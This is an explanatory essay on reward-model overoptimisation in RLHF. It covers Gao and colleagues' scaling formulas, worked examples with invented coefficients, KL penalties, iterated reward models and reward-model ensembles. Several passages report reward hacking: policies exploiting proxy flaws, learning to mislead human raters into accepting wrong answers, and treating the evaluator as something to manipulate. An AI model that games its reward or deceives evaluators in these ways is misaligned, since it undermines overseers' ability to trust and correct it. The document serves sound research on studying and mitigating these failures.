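For reinforcement learning, the average falls with the logarithm of the distance instead. Each doubling of d lowers it by b·log 2, or about 0.69b, so it falls as much between d = 1 and d = 2 as between d = 10 and d = 20. The coefficient a is the gold reward at d = 1, where the logarithm is zero.

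In both formulas, a measures how much real improvement comes from optimising the proxy early on, and b measures how quickly further optimisation reduces it. If b were zero, the gold reward would keep rising in a straight line, as the proxy reward roughly does, but with any positive b it eventually falls.

The best-of-n formula is even simpler in terms of the KL divergence itself:

R = a·√KL − b·KL.

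The benefit grows with the square root of the divergence, while the damage grows in proportion to the divergence itself, so the damage eventually exceeds the benefit.

### Where the peaks lie

The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, R = a·d − b·d², and its slope is a − 2b·d. Setting this to zero gives

d = a / 2b, with a gold reward of a² / 4b.

The maximum gold score is a²/4b, and the position of the peak is a/2b. A caption in the paper wrongly labels a/2b as the maximum score.

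For reinforcement learning, the slope of d(a − b·log d) is a − b·log d − b. It is zero when log d = a/b − 1, so

d = exp(a/b − 1), with a gold reward of b·d.

The value follows because at that point the bracket a − b·log d equals b.

With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the gold reward for best-of-n peaks at 1.25, where d = 2.5 and the KL divergence is 6.25 nats. Reaching that divergence takes about 1,400 samples per prompt, by the formula log n − (n − 1)/n.

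| Samples drawn (n) | d | Average gain per unit of d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 0.64 | 1.15 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.37 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.28 | 1.02 |

Sixteen samples bring 79% of the gain at the peak, and 64 samples bring 92%. Past the peak, the gold reward falls slowly. At 60,000 samples, more than 40 times as many as at the peak, it is only 7% below its maximum. It returns to zero at d = a/b = 5, a KL divergence of 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples. In this example, a developer who uses best-of-n would run out of computing power long before the answers became worse than the starting policy's. With a weak proxy that has a larger b, the gold reward would peak much sooner.

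With a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, which are also invented values, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e² ≈ 7.4 (a KL divergence of 55 nats), where the gold reward is 1.48. It returns to zero at d = exp(a/b), which is e times the value of d at the peak. For best-of-n the factor is 2, so the decline is more drawn out for reinforcement learning.

The position of this peak depends exponentially on a/b, so it's much harder to predict. If a developer underestimates b by a sixth in both examples, the predicted peak for best-of-n moves from 6.25 to 9 nats, and stopping there would lose 4% of the achievable gain. For reinforcement learning, the predicted peak moves from 55 to 181 nats, and stopping there would lose 27%.

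### The test at 60,000 samples

A formula with two free coefficients can fit a gentle curve and still predict poorly beyond the data. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then drew up to 60,000 samples per prompt, reaching about 10 nats, and compared the new measurements with curves fitted only to the earlier ones. They report that the predictions were accurate, and describe the result as a true advance prediction because they had chosen the formula beforehand.

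This is good evidence that the formula can predict new results as well as fit known ones. In the invented example, the data up to n = 1,000 would stop slightly short of the peak, so the formula would have to predict a decline that nobody had observed.

But sixty times as many samples increase d by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16, so the extrapolation is shorter than it seems from the sample counts. Gao and colleagues also show the match as plotted curves and don't give a numerical error.

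The test of the reinforcement-learning formula was easier to pass. The researchers again fitted the coefficients to the early part of each run and compared the extrapolated curve with the rest. However, they had chosen this formula after trying several others on the full data, so they already knew it could fit the later part.

The KL divergences on the horizontal axis of the best-of-n test are also uncertain, because Gao and colleagues calculated them from n with the formula that Beirami and colleagues later proved to be only an upper bound. Suppose the highest-scoring answer to a riddle is a single word that the starting policy writes once in 1,000 attempts. At n = 60,000, best-of-n finds it almost every time, and the divergence is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, whereas the formula gives 10. Some of the InstructGPT prompts call for answers that short, so the true average at n = 60,000 was probably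 somewhat below 10 nats.

### Where the formulas fail

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. For best-of-n it looks like a straight line in d, but it bends slightly downwards, and a linear fit worked poorly. The formulas that worked for the gold reward gave much smaller values of b, as expected for a curve that hardly bends, but their extrapolations to larger KL divergences were systematically too low. The proxy reward eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, as it had in Anthropic's experiments, though with a bend near the start.

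The gold reward follows a neater formula than the proxy reward, which is a little odd because the optimisation doesn't target the gold reward directly. Developers have little need to predict the proxy reward, since it is easy to measure. But without a reliable formula for it, there is also no reliable formula for the gap between the two rewards.

The reinforcement-learning formula also fails at the very start of training. Its slope, a − b − b·log d, grows without limit as d approaches zero, so the first tiny step away from the starting policy would bring an infinite gain per unit of d. That is impossible under fairly mild assumptions. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved an upper limit on what any method can gain:

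gain in average reward ≤ σ · √(2·KL).

The upper limit that Bai and colleagues guessed holds if the rewards of the starting policy's outputs are sub-Gaussian, whether or not they are normally distributed. Sub-Gaussian means that extreme rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

The proof rests on a standard inequality. For any policy π and any positive number λ,

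λ · (gain in average reward) ≤ KL + log E₀[ exp(λ(r − r̄)) ],

where E₀ is an average over the starting policy's outputs and r̄ is their average reward. For a sub-Gaussian reward, the last term is at most λ²σ²/2. Dividing by λ gives

gain ≤ KL/λ + λσ²/2,

and the right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2·KL)/σ, where it equals σ·√(2·KL).

The limit applies to both the gold reward and the proxy. With σ = 1 and the invented coefficients a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the reinforcement-learning formula exceeds the limit only below about 0.0003 nats. The infinite slope is therefore a flaw in the formula, but it has almost no effect on predictions at distances of practical interest.

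Gao and colleagues tried to remove it. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) makes the slope at the start finite, but the resulting formula extrapolated substantially worse. They also tried a power law,

R = d (a − b·d^γ),

which has a finite slope but needs a third coefficient, γ. The best fits had small values of γ, and for small γ the power law turns into the logarithmic formula. This follows from the fact that (d^γ − 1)/γ approaches log d as γ shrinks towards zero, so a power law with suitably adjusted a and b becomes almost indistinguishable from d(a − b·log d). The logarithm thus saves a coefficient at almost no cost in accuracy.

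With γ = 1, the power law is exactly the best-of-n formula, so both laws belong to one family and differ in how sharply returns diminish with distance. Gao and colleagues suspected a deeper theoretical reason for these shapes, but found the formulas by trial and error rather than deriving them.

### Reinforcement learning against best-of-n

At first, reinforcement learning gains less gold reward than best-of-n for the same KL divergence, and its gold reward starts to decline at a much larger KL divergence. In the invented examples, best-of-n reaches a gold reward of 1 at 1.9 nats, while reinforcement learning reaches it at 5.4 nats.

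Best-of-n only selects among the starting policy's own answers, and its divergence from that policy grows slowly with n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the policy that the previous update produced, so changes build up. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d, its square root, grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Doubling the number of steps therefore roughly doubles d, while doubling n increases it only slightly.

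The curves for PPO and best-of-n look much alike when the gold reward is plotted against the proxy reward instead of d. At a given proxy reward, the two methods produce policies with similar gold rewards. With both methods, the gold reward rises and then falls as the proxy reward increases.

Reinforcement learning still starts with a larger proxy-gold gap than best-of-n, so it needs a higher proxy reward to match the same gold reward, but it later peaks at a higher gold reward. A developer who has enough compute for the training and knows when to stop could therefore get better answers from reinforcement learning, even though it uses more KL divergence. The experiment used mostly default PPO settings, and Gao and colleagues caution that other settings might produce different trends.

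### Why KL cannot compare methods

In this experiment, best-of-n and PPO policies at the same KL divergence had clearly not been optimised equally hard, so KL divergence does not measure the amount of optimisation across methods. At 6 nats, best-of-n may be close to its peak while a PPO policy is still well short of its own. Someone who compared the two at that point might wrongly conclude that reinforcement learning is safer, when its proxy-gold gap has had less chance to open up because the policy has been optimised less.

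Gao and colleagues explained in the forum discussion that they had used KL mainly because earlier work did. OpenAI had already warned in April 2022 that "not all nats are equal", because best-of-n achieves more than reinforcement learning when the KL budget is small.

Best-of-n comes close to the highest proxy reward that any method can reach at the same KL divergence. If the proxy reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 1,000 samples scores 3.24 above the mean on average. The upper limit at that divergence is 3.44, so best-of-n achieves 94% of it. Mroueh also compares best-of-n with the ideal solution of the reinforcement-learning problem, which is the policy with the highest reward for a given KL budget. For bounded rewards, the two policies become nearly the same as n grows. The extra divergence in PPO runs therefore comes from the path that training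 takes and is not inherent to reinforcement learning.

Changes that have nothing to do with the reward can add a lot to the KL divergence. Suppose training has moved a policy by 4 nats in ways that raise the reward, but the policy has also started opening every answer with a phrase that the starting policy opened with once in 1,000 answers. If the phrase is independent of the rest of the answer, it adds ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. This raises the divergence from 4 to 10.9 nats without changing the reward.

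A serious change in behaviour, on the other hand, can cost almost nothing. Imagine a harmful kind of answer that the starting policy gives once in a million attempts and the trained policy gives once in a hundred. This is a 10,000-fold increase, and users would notice it. Yet it can add as little as

0.01 · log(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 · log(0.99 / 0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats.

The figure is so low because the other 99% of answers have hardly changed. A small divergence therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy still behaves like the one it started from.

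A policy that uses its KL efficiently is efficient only at raising the reward being optimised. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, stress that how useful best-of-n is depends critically on the quality of the proxy reward. An efficient method gains more proxy reward per nat, but with a poor proxy it also reaches the decline in true reward after fewer nats. Methods can also carry different risks at the same divergence. According to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), with certain heavy-tailed rewards, best-of-n avoids a severe failure that remains possible under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

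Gao and colleagues suggest the proxy reward as another measure of optimisation, since both methods directly increase it. Using it brings the two sets of curves much closer together. But it depends on the proxy, so it can't serve as a common scale for policies trained against different reward models. At a given KL divergence, it can also rise while the gold reward stays the same, as happened when they added a KL penalty. To compare methods, an experimenter has to measure the gold reward throughout each run and compare the peaks.

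## What moved the 2022 curves: reward-model size, policy size, KL penalty and repeated rounds

The coefficients a and b determine where the gold reward peaks and how high it gets. Gao and colleagues tested how they change with the size of the proxy reward model, the number of comparisons it learned from, the size of the policy and the strength of the KL penalty. They also used their formula to predict the effect of retraining the reward model partway through optimisation.

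### Larger reward models

With the policy and the number of comparisons held fixed, larger proxies allowed more optimisation before the gold reward fell. For best-of-n, each of the two coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size, by a roughly constant amount for every tenfold increase in parameter count.

The pattern for reinforcement learning was simpler. The same value of the coefficient a fitted every proxy from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and only b fell as the proxies grew. Since a is the gold reward at d = 1, all the fitted curves pass through the same point at a KL divergence of 1 nat. A larger reward model has an advantage only beyond that point, so a developer who compares two reward models after a very short training run could easily conclude that the smaller one is just as good.

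Later in training the difference can be huge, because the position of the peak depends exponentially on a/b. Suppose that a is 0.6 and that b falls by 0.05 with each tenfold increase in the proxy's size (both are invented values):

| Proxy's size | b | KL divergence at the peak | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 0.25 | 16 nats | 1.0 |
| 300 million | 0.20 | 55 nats | 1.5 |
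| 3 billion | 0.15 | 403 nats | 3.0 |

Three more tenfold increases would bring b to zero, and the gold reward would then never fall. A reward model trained on a finite set of comparisons is unlikely to be that robust, so the logarithmic trend probably stops holding somewhere beyond the sizes tested.

Larger reward models have also helped in more recent experiments. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a technical report on reasoning models, describes training one 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The largest gave the best scores on a benchmark of open-ended questions, even after a correction for style. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy gained reward mainly by writing longer answers, but with the largest, answer length stayed much more stable. The choice of reward model changed scores on coding benchmarks by less than 1%.

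In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as judges and a 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold standard. For judges that gave a verdict without written reasoning, the trend was again logarithmic, and each doubling in size was associated with a gain of about 136 Elo points in the policy's gold rating. The gains continued when the judge was larger than the policy. For judges that reasoned first, the trend was less regular, and the 8-billion-parameter judge produced a slightly better policy than the 14-billion-parameter one. The fit is based on only 16 training configurations and was not tested on other runs.

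### More comparisons

More data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no relation between data and the coefficients a and b as simple as the one for reward-model size. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) was the first to give a simpler relation between data and performance, which covers both the number of comparisons and the KL divergence.

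Reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and optimising against them achieved little. Above that threshold, all of them improved with more data, the larger ones generally faster. The threshold was about the same for all sizes, although larger models might be expected to need fewer examples to start improving. This result contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings, so the researchers warned that it might be a quirk of their setup.

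A small dataset also means few training steps, and that alone could have caused the threshold. To check, they trained some reward models for four passes over 2,000 comparisons and others for one pass over 8,000, so that both groups processed the same number of examples.

| Training data | Loss on held-out comparisons | Typical probability given to the preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pure guessing | 0.693 | 50.0% |
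| 2,000 comparisons, once | 0.686 | 50.4% |
| 2,000 comparisons, four times | 0.684 | 50.5% |
| 8,000 comparisons, once | 0.655 | 52.0% |

The probabilities are geometric means calculated from the losses. Repeating the same comparisons didn't change the gold reward, while using four times as many distinct ones raised it substantially. The reward models had lacked information rather than training time. Human labels are noisier than the gold model's, so a project that relies on people may well need more than 2,000 comparisons.

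Gao and colleagues also suspected that reward models with equal validation loss would be equally robust, regardless of their size and the amount of training data, and found weak evidence for this. If it held generally, developers could choose a reward model by its validation loss, without running any reinforcement learning. But Raychev and colleagues found a counterexample when they saved one reward model at several points in its training. The version that agreed with the gold standard on 79.2% of held-out comparisons produced a better policy than a later version that agreed on 82.3%.

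### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, optimised against a proxy of 12 million parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same, although a larger policy might be expected to find the proxy's flaws sooner. The results were similar with a proxy of 3 billion parameters.

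The 2022 paper cites a possible explanation from work that treats this kind of training as Bayesian inference, with the starting policy as the prior. On this view, a larger policy models the human demonstrations it learned from better, but optimisation reweights its answers in much the same way as a smaller policy's.

The 2022 experiments compared only two policy sizes, one five times the other, which is too few to fit a trend. Later work gives some support to the finding that larger policies gain less. In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), the average improvement from training against a 32-billion-parameter reward model fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9 to 200 billion parameters.

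The claim that the peak stays in the same place is less secure. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports on training without a reference policy to constrain the optimised one. At similar KL divergences, a 2.8-billion-parameter policy overoptimised severely, while policies of 1 and 6.9 billion parameters did not collapse immediately. This is evidence that the safe KL divergence varies between models, but not that larger policies are more prone to overoptimisation, since the policy that failed was the middle-sized one.

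Raychev and colleagues did see larger policies peak earlier when the judge reasoned before its verdict. The gold rating of the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked near step 130 and that of the 4-billion-parameter policy near step 320, while two smaller policies were still near their best when the recorded runs ended at about step 460. But these peaks are measured in training steps, and the larger policies may have moved further in KL per step. In the 2022 experiment, the 6-billion-parameter policy moved less far in KL than the smaller policy over the same number of steps. With judges that gave only a verdict, larger policies reached higher gold ratings.

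### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested the KL penalty using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the KL divergence level off sooner, but the gold reward at any given divergence was the same with or without the penalty. Stopping an unpenalised run at the divergence where a penalised run levelled off would therefore have produced an equally good policy.

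The KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, probably because it penalises every change to the policy, including changes that don't affect the reward, so more of the remaining change raises the proxy reward. The gold reward did not rise with it, so the proxy-gold gap widened. The researchers therefore left the penalty out of their other runs.

If the penalty only slows optimisation, a developer has to know where the peak is to set the penalty's strength, and too strong a penalty stops the improvement early. This may have happened in some of the 2026 story-writing runs. Raychev and colleagues trained their policies by direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers and has its own coefficient, β, to keep the policy near its starting point. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the best gold rating from 357 to 1,122 Elo, although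 the rating did not rise with every reduction.

Gao and colleagues said the early-stopping result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. This may be because PPO already holds each update close to a recent version of the policy, which in their experiments seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty tied to the starting policy. They could not explain the difference. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found a possibly related effect in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. When they periodically reset the reference policy in the KL penalty, training ended in regions where the reward model was more accurate.

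They also note that some developers have dropped the KL penalty when rewards come from fixed rules, since it slows training and may not improve the result. They add that dropping it when rewards come from reward models or model judges risks reward hacking. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty "a last-resort hedge" because it limits how far the policy can follow a bad proxy without improving the proxy.

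### What the coefficients might mean

Gao and colleagues connect their coefficients to the four kinds of Goodhart's law. The gold reward grows more slowly with d than the proxy reward from the start. They attribute this initial difference in slope, which depends on a, to regressional Goodhart. Causal Goodhart would look much the same on their graphs.

They attribute the later fall in gold reward, and so most of b, to extremal Goodhart, as the policy's answers become unlike those the reward model was trained on. If they are right, the decrease in b with reward-model size means that larger reward models stay accurate further from their training data.

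This reading fits *b* better than *a*. A larger reward model should be both more robust and less noisy, and less noise should raise *a*. In reinforcement learning, however, *a* stayed constant across a thousandfold range of reward-model sizes. The experiment also didn't measure noise or unfamiliar answers separately, so linking each coefficient to a cause is a reasonable interpretation rather than a finding.

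The formulas leave out adversarial Goodhart, and Gao and colleagues warned that the laws might break down, perhaps suddenly, once policies could deliberately manipulate a reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues, describes policies that learn to treat the evaluator as separate from the task and as something to manipulate. The 2022 curves don't show how such a policy would behave at a large KL divergence.

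### Retraining the reward model in rounds

If the reward model becomes unreliable because the policy's answers have changed, an obvious remedy is to stop, collect comparisons between the new answers, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues worked out what their reinforcement-learning formula implies for this procedure. They made two assumptions:

- The coefficients a and b are the same in every round.
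- Distances add up, so that k rounds of length d/k take the policy a total distance d from its starting point.

Each round then gains

(d/k) · (a − b·log(d/k)).

Multiplying by k and writing log(d/k) as log d − log k gives the total:

R = d (a − b·log d + b·log k).

k rounds add b·d·log k to the gold reward, compared with a single run over the same distance. The term containing a doesn't change, so under the Goodhart interpretation, new reward models reduce the extremal losses but not the regressional ones. With a = 0.6, b = 0.2 and d = 7.4, one round yields a gold reward of 1.48, two yield 2.50 and four yield 3.53.

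At a fixed total distance, each extra round therefore adds less than the one before. But a developer with fresh reward models can also increase the total distance. Under these assumptions, the total gain is highest when every round runs to its own peak, at d/k = exp(a/b − 1), and it then equals k times the peak gain of a single run.

The formula can't hold for very large k, because it implies that splitting a fixed distance into ever more rounds would raise the reward without limit. This happens because very short rounds fall near d = 0, where the formula is unrealistic. Gao and colleagues expected a maximum useful k but didn't measure it.

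Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the procedure for four rounds. They used a policy of 410 million parameters, proxies of 70 or 160 million and a gold reward model of 7 billion. Every round gathered new preferences on 1,000 instructions and ran 6,000 PPO steps. They varied three choices:

- *Data.* The new reward model learned from the latest comparisons only, from all comparisons so far, or from an equal sample of every round's comparisons.
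- *Reward.* The policy trained against the latest reward model, the average or the minimum of all the reward models' scores, or a single model made by averaging their weights.
- *Starting point.* The policy restarted from the original one, continued from the previous round's, or began at a blend of earlier policies.

In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original one kept a positive gold reward even at large divergences, whichever comparisons the reward model was trained on. Training on all the comparisons worked best, but training on only the latest ones also prevented the collapse, even though each reward model then had no more data than in the first round. So some of the benefit must come from where the comparisons are gathered, not only from their number.

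Combining several reward models was no better than using the latest one when the proxies had 70 million parameters, but it helped more when they had 160 million. Restarting from the original policy was most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round kept that round's overoptimisation, and after the second round their average gold reward never rose above zero. The blended policies improved steadily but didn't reach the level of the restarted ones.

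For most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. This supports the direction of the 2022 prediction but doesn't test its size, since Wolf and colleagues did not fit b·d·log k to their data. Their best method also violates both assumptions, because reward models trained on accumulated data become more accurate, which changes the coefficients, and a policy that restarts every round doesn't accumulate distance. When the policy continued from round to round, each round ran for a fixed number of steps and went far past its peak. Under the formula, such a round can lose reward, and repeating it would add to the loss. A proper test would stop each round near its peak and continue from there.

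Retraining the reward model may not always require fresh labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrained it on the original comparisons but weighted each one by how much more probable its two answers had become under the current policy. If both answers are three times as probable as they were under the starting policy, their comparison gets nine times the weight. This made the reward model more accurate on the current policy's answers and led to better final policies in summarisation and chat. The method can only reweight answers already in the dataset, so a few comparisons can dominate once the policy has moved far from its starting point.

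### When the judge is a person

The 2022 experiment leaves out human mistakes, such as preferring an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. A larger reward model, more comparisons and extra rounds all bring the proxy closer to the labels it is trained on. If labellers mistake the appearance of grasping for success, the policy would learn to produce that appearance more reliably with these changes.

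A gold model can also miss faults that a reader would notice. Raychev and colleagues used a gold judge that agreed with Reddit users' votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories. In one configuration with a high gold rating, 94% of the policy's stories at its peak opened with the same line. The judge compared two stories at a time, so it could not detect how often the line recurred.

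## Repeating the result and trying to flatten the curve, from 2023

The 2022 curves came from one laboratory, which used closed GPT-3 models and a reward model in place of human raters. From 2023, other researchers looked for the same rise and fall in gold reward with open models, human raters and other training methods, and tried to prevent the fall. A successful remedy lets a policy be optimised further before its gold reward peaks, or raises the peak. Some remedies only stop the optimisation earlier, as the KL penalty did in the 2022 experiments.

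### Human raters and simulated ones

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) describe a simulator for training from human feedback, in which language models such as GPT-4 replace human raters at about a fiftieth of the cost. To check the simulator, they collected 10,000 comparisons from people and ran the same training methods on both kinds of feedback. Overoptimisation appeared with the human feedback, and the simulator reproduced it only after they made the simulated raters less consistent.

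A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the human raters 65% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another (66%). But training on its labels gave qualitatively different results from training on human labels, especially for overoptimisation. Dubois and colleagues therefore built 13 simulated raters from different models and prompts, and reversed a random 25% of their choices.

A model can therefore agree with people often and still be a poor substitute for them in this kind of experiment. A reward model can probably learn one consistent judge's preferences more accurately than a crowd's, which leaves the policy fewer errors to exploit. The 2022 gold model was perfectly consistent, so this result supports the suspicion that the 2022 curves understate the problem.

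Moderate optimisation with PPO still raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against Davinci003, an OpenAI model of the time, from 44% to 55%.

Human approval can be a poor gold reward. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct, then compared their verdicts with the known solutions. Training from human feedback made the answers more convincing but no more likely to be correct, so a graph of approval would rise while a graph of correctness stayed roughly flat. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18.3 points on programming problems.

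### Several reward models instead of one

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the 2022 design with openly available models. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model that Dubois and colleagues had trained on human preferences. The researchers trained the proxies on answers to 46,000 instructions, and in most runs they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

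The gold reward rose and fell much as it had in 2022, and larger proxies and more data again helped. But with best-of-n, Coste and colleagues found the fall hard to observe without label noise, even with up to 12,500 samples per prompt (8.4 nats).

They then replaced the single proxy with an ensemble, a group of reward models that all score the same answer. Their five members learned from identical data and differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples. The researchers combined the five scores in three ways:

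- *Mean*: the average score.
- *Worst case*: the lowest score.
- *Variance-penalised*: the average score minus λ times the variance of the five scores, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose that the models agree about answer A, while one of them wildly overrates answer B (the scores are invented):

| | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
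| Answer A | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Answer B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 4.0 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

The mean is higher for B, so a policy can still gain from one model's mistake. The worst-case score prevents this as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the answer, but it may also reject good answers that a single member scores too low.

In best-of-n with noisy labels, the gold reward under the mean eventually fell. Under the two conservative objectives it showed no decline up to 12,500 samples. The ensembles' final gold reward was up to about 75% higher than the average for a single reward model, and up to about 30% higher without label noise. Such percentages depend on where the gold scale has its zero, so win rates are easier to interpret. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the gold model scored the ensemble's answer above a single reward model's,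 with 25% label noise:

| Size of each reward model | Method | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-n | 57.7% | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| 7 million | PPO | 50.8% | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| 44 million | Best-of-n | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| 44 million | PPO | 60.2% | 62.2% | 63.0% |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-n | 72.3% | 71.2% | 73.8% |
| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2% | 62.9% | 63.1% |

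The 75% gain that Coste and colleagues measured with the 44-million-parameter models corresponds to winning about 58% of comparisons. Ensembles still help as the reward models grow, so they provide a benefit beyond that of size alone.

In PPO without a KL penalty, the conservative objectives reduced the decline, and adding a small penalty of 0.01 removed the rest without a notable loss of performance. A policy trained against a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 and lost a good deal of performance. When the researchers extended a run with noisy labels and the small penalty from 3,000 to 10,000 steps, the ensembles' gold reward stayed close to its best. In this experiment, conservative ensembles did more than early stopping can, because they raised the gold reward and turned the decline into a plateau.

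The variance within the ensemble helps to explain why the mean did worse. During PPO on noisy labels, the variance of the five scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean was evidently moving towards answers that only some of the models overrated.

Choosing the best single member in advance would have been difficult, because the reward model with the highest validation loss did not overoptimise while others with lower losses did. This is further evidence against Gao and colleagues' idea that equal validation loss means equal robustness.

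### Errors that reward models share

Ensembles did not prevent factual errors in some of the answers. For a prompt asking for the closest airport to Seattle, the PPO policy trained on a single reward model named the right airport and then repeated several times that it was a major hub. The policies trained with conservative ensembles avoided the repetition, but one put the airport 43 miles away and the other 70. The conservative best-of-n answers gave 10.7 and 23.7 miles. At most one of these distances can be right, and using five reward models instead of one helps little if none of them can check a distance.

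Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied shared errors of this kind. They pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Each version had a different pretraining seed, which controlled its initial weights and the sample of text it learned from. The researchers then fine-tuned each version five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each task and size.

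On held-out data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. In summarisation at the largest size, they agreed with human choices 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when each model selected answers by best-of-n, it rated its selections higher than the other models did, and models with a different pretraining seed rated them lowest. When choosing the best of 16 answers, two models with different pretraining seeds picked different ones more than half the time.

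Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification, because the comparisons determine how to score ordinary answers but not unusual ones. Fine-tuning starts from the features a model learned in pretraining, so copies of the same pretrained model tend to score unusual answers in similar ways. Models pretrained with different seeds have more varied features and make more varied mistakes.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. Suppose that every model's error has variance σ² and that the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The error of the average of k models then has variance

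σ² · [ ρ + (1 − ρ)/k ].

With five models and ρ = 0.5, averaging reduces the variance only to 60% of σ², and even infinitely many models would leave 50%. With ρ = 0.2, five models reduce it to 36%. Different pretraining seeds help because they lower ρ. A penalty on disagreement can't remove the error that all the models share, because that error produces no disagreement.

Combining the scores also requires a common zero point, because each reward model's is arbitrary and can differ from prompt to prompt. If one model gives every answer to a prompt a very low score, the other four have no effect on the worst-case objective. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each comparison, which moves every model's scores towards the same zero point.

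With the largest reward models, summaries chosen by best-of-n beat the starting policy's summaries in 90% of comparisons when the reward model was an ensemble whose members had different pretraining seeds. The win rate was 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% for single reward models. These experiments stopped at 64 samples, or 3.2 nats, which is too little optimisation to learn much about a decline.

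Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further from their starting point. In the clearest cases of overoptimisation, the score from a larger reward model, used only for evaluation, fell. This happened with single reward models and with many ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. When the members had different pretraining seeds, it happened only with the smallest reward models. This evaluation understated the problem because the larger model was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a Google language model not trained on those comparisons, showed more overoptimisation.

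Eisenstein and colleagues also tracked particular habits during training:

- In the assistant task, the share of answers containing a list rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%.
- In summarisation of Reddit posts, summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the post.
- In a task that rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes a factual mistake less likely.

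The ensembles did not prevent any of these changes, because every reward model in them rewarded the changes. In the preference data, for example, preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones, but every reward model had learned to associate length with quality, and the policy produced summaries far longer than those in the data. Ensembles tend to disagree about borderline cases but underestimate their uncertainty far from the training data, which is where optimisation moves the answers.

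Coste and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion partly because of how they introduced errors into their data. They reversed labels at random, so the wrong labels had no connection with length or style. Models trained from different seeds probably fit such noise somewhat differently, so combining them can cancel part of it. But human raters who like long answers make the same mistake repeatedly, and every model in the ensemble learns it. The studies also measured reinforcement learning differently. Coste and colleagues followed single runs over time, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained to near convergence at each strength of the KL penalty. On the evidence of both studies, ensembles raise the peak and delay the decline, but they don't eliminate the decline when the data are human preferences.

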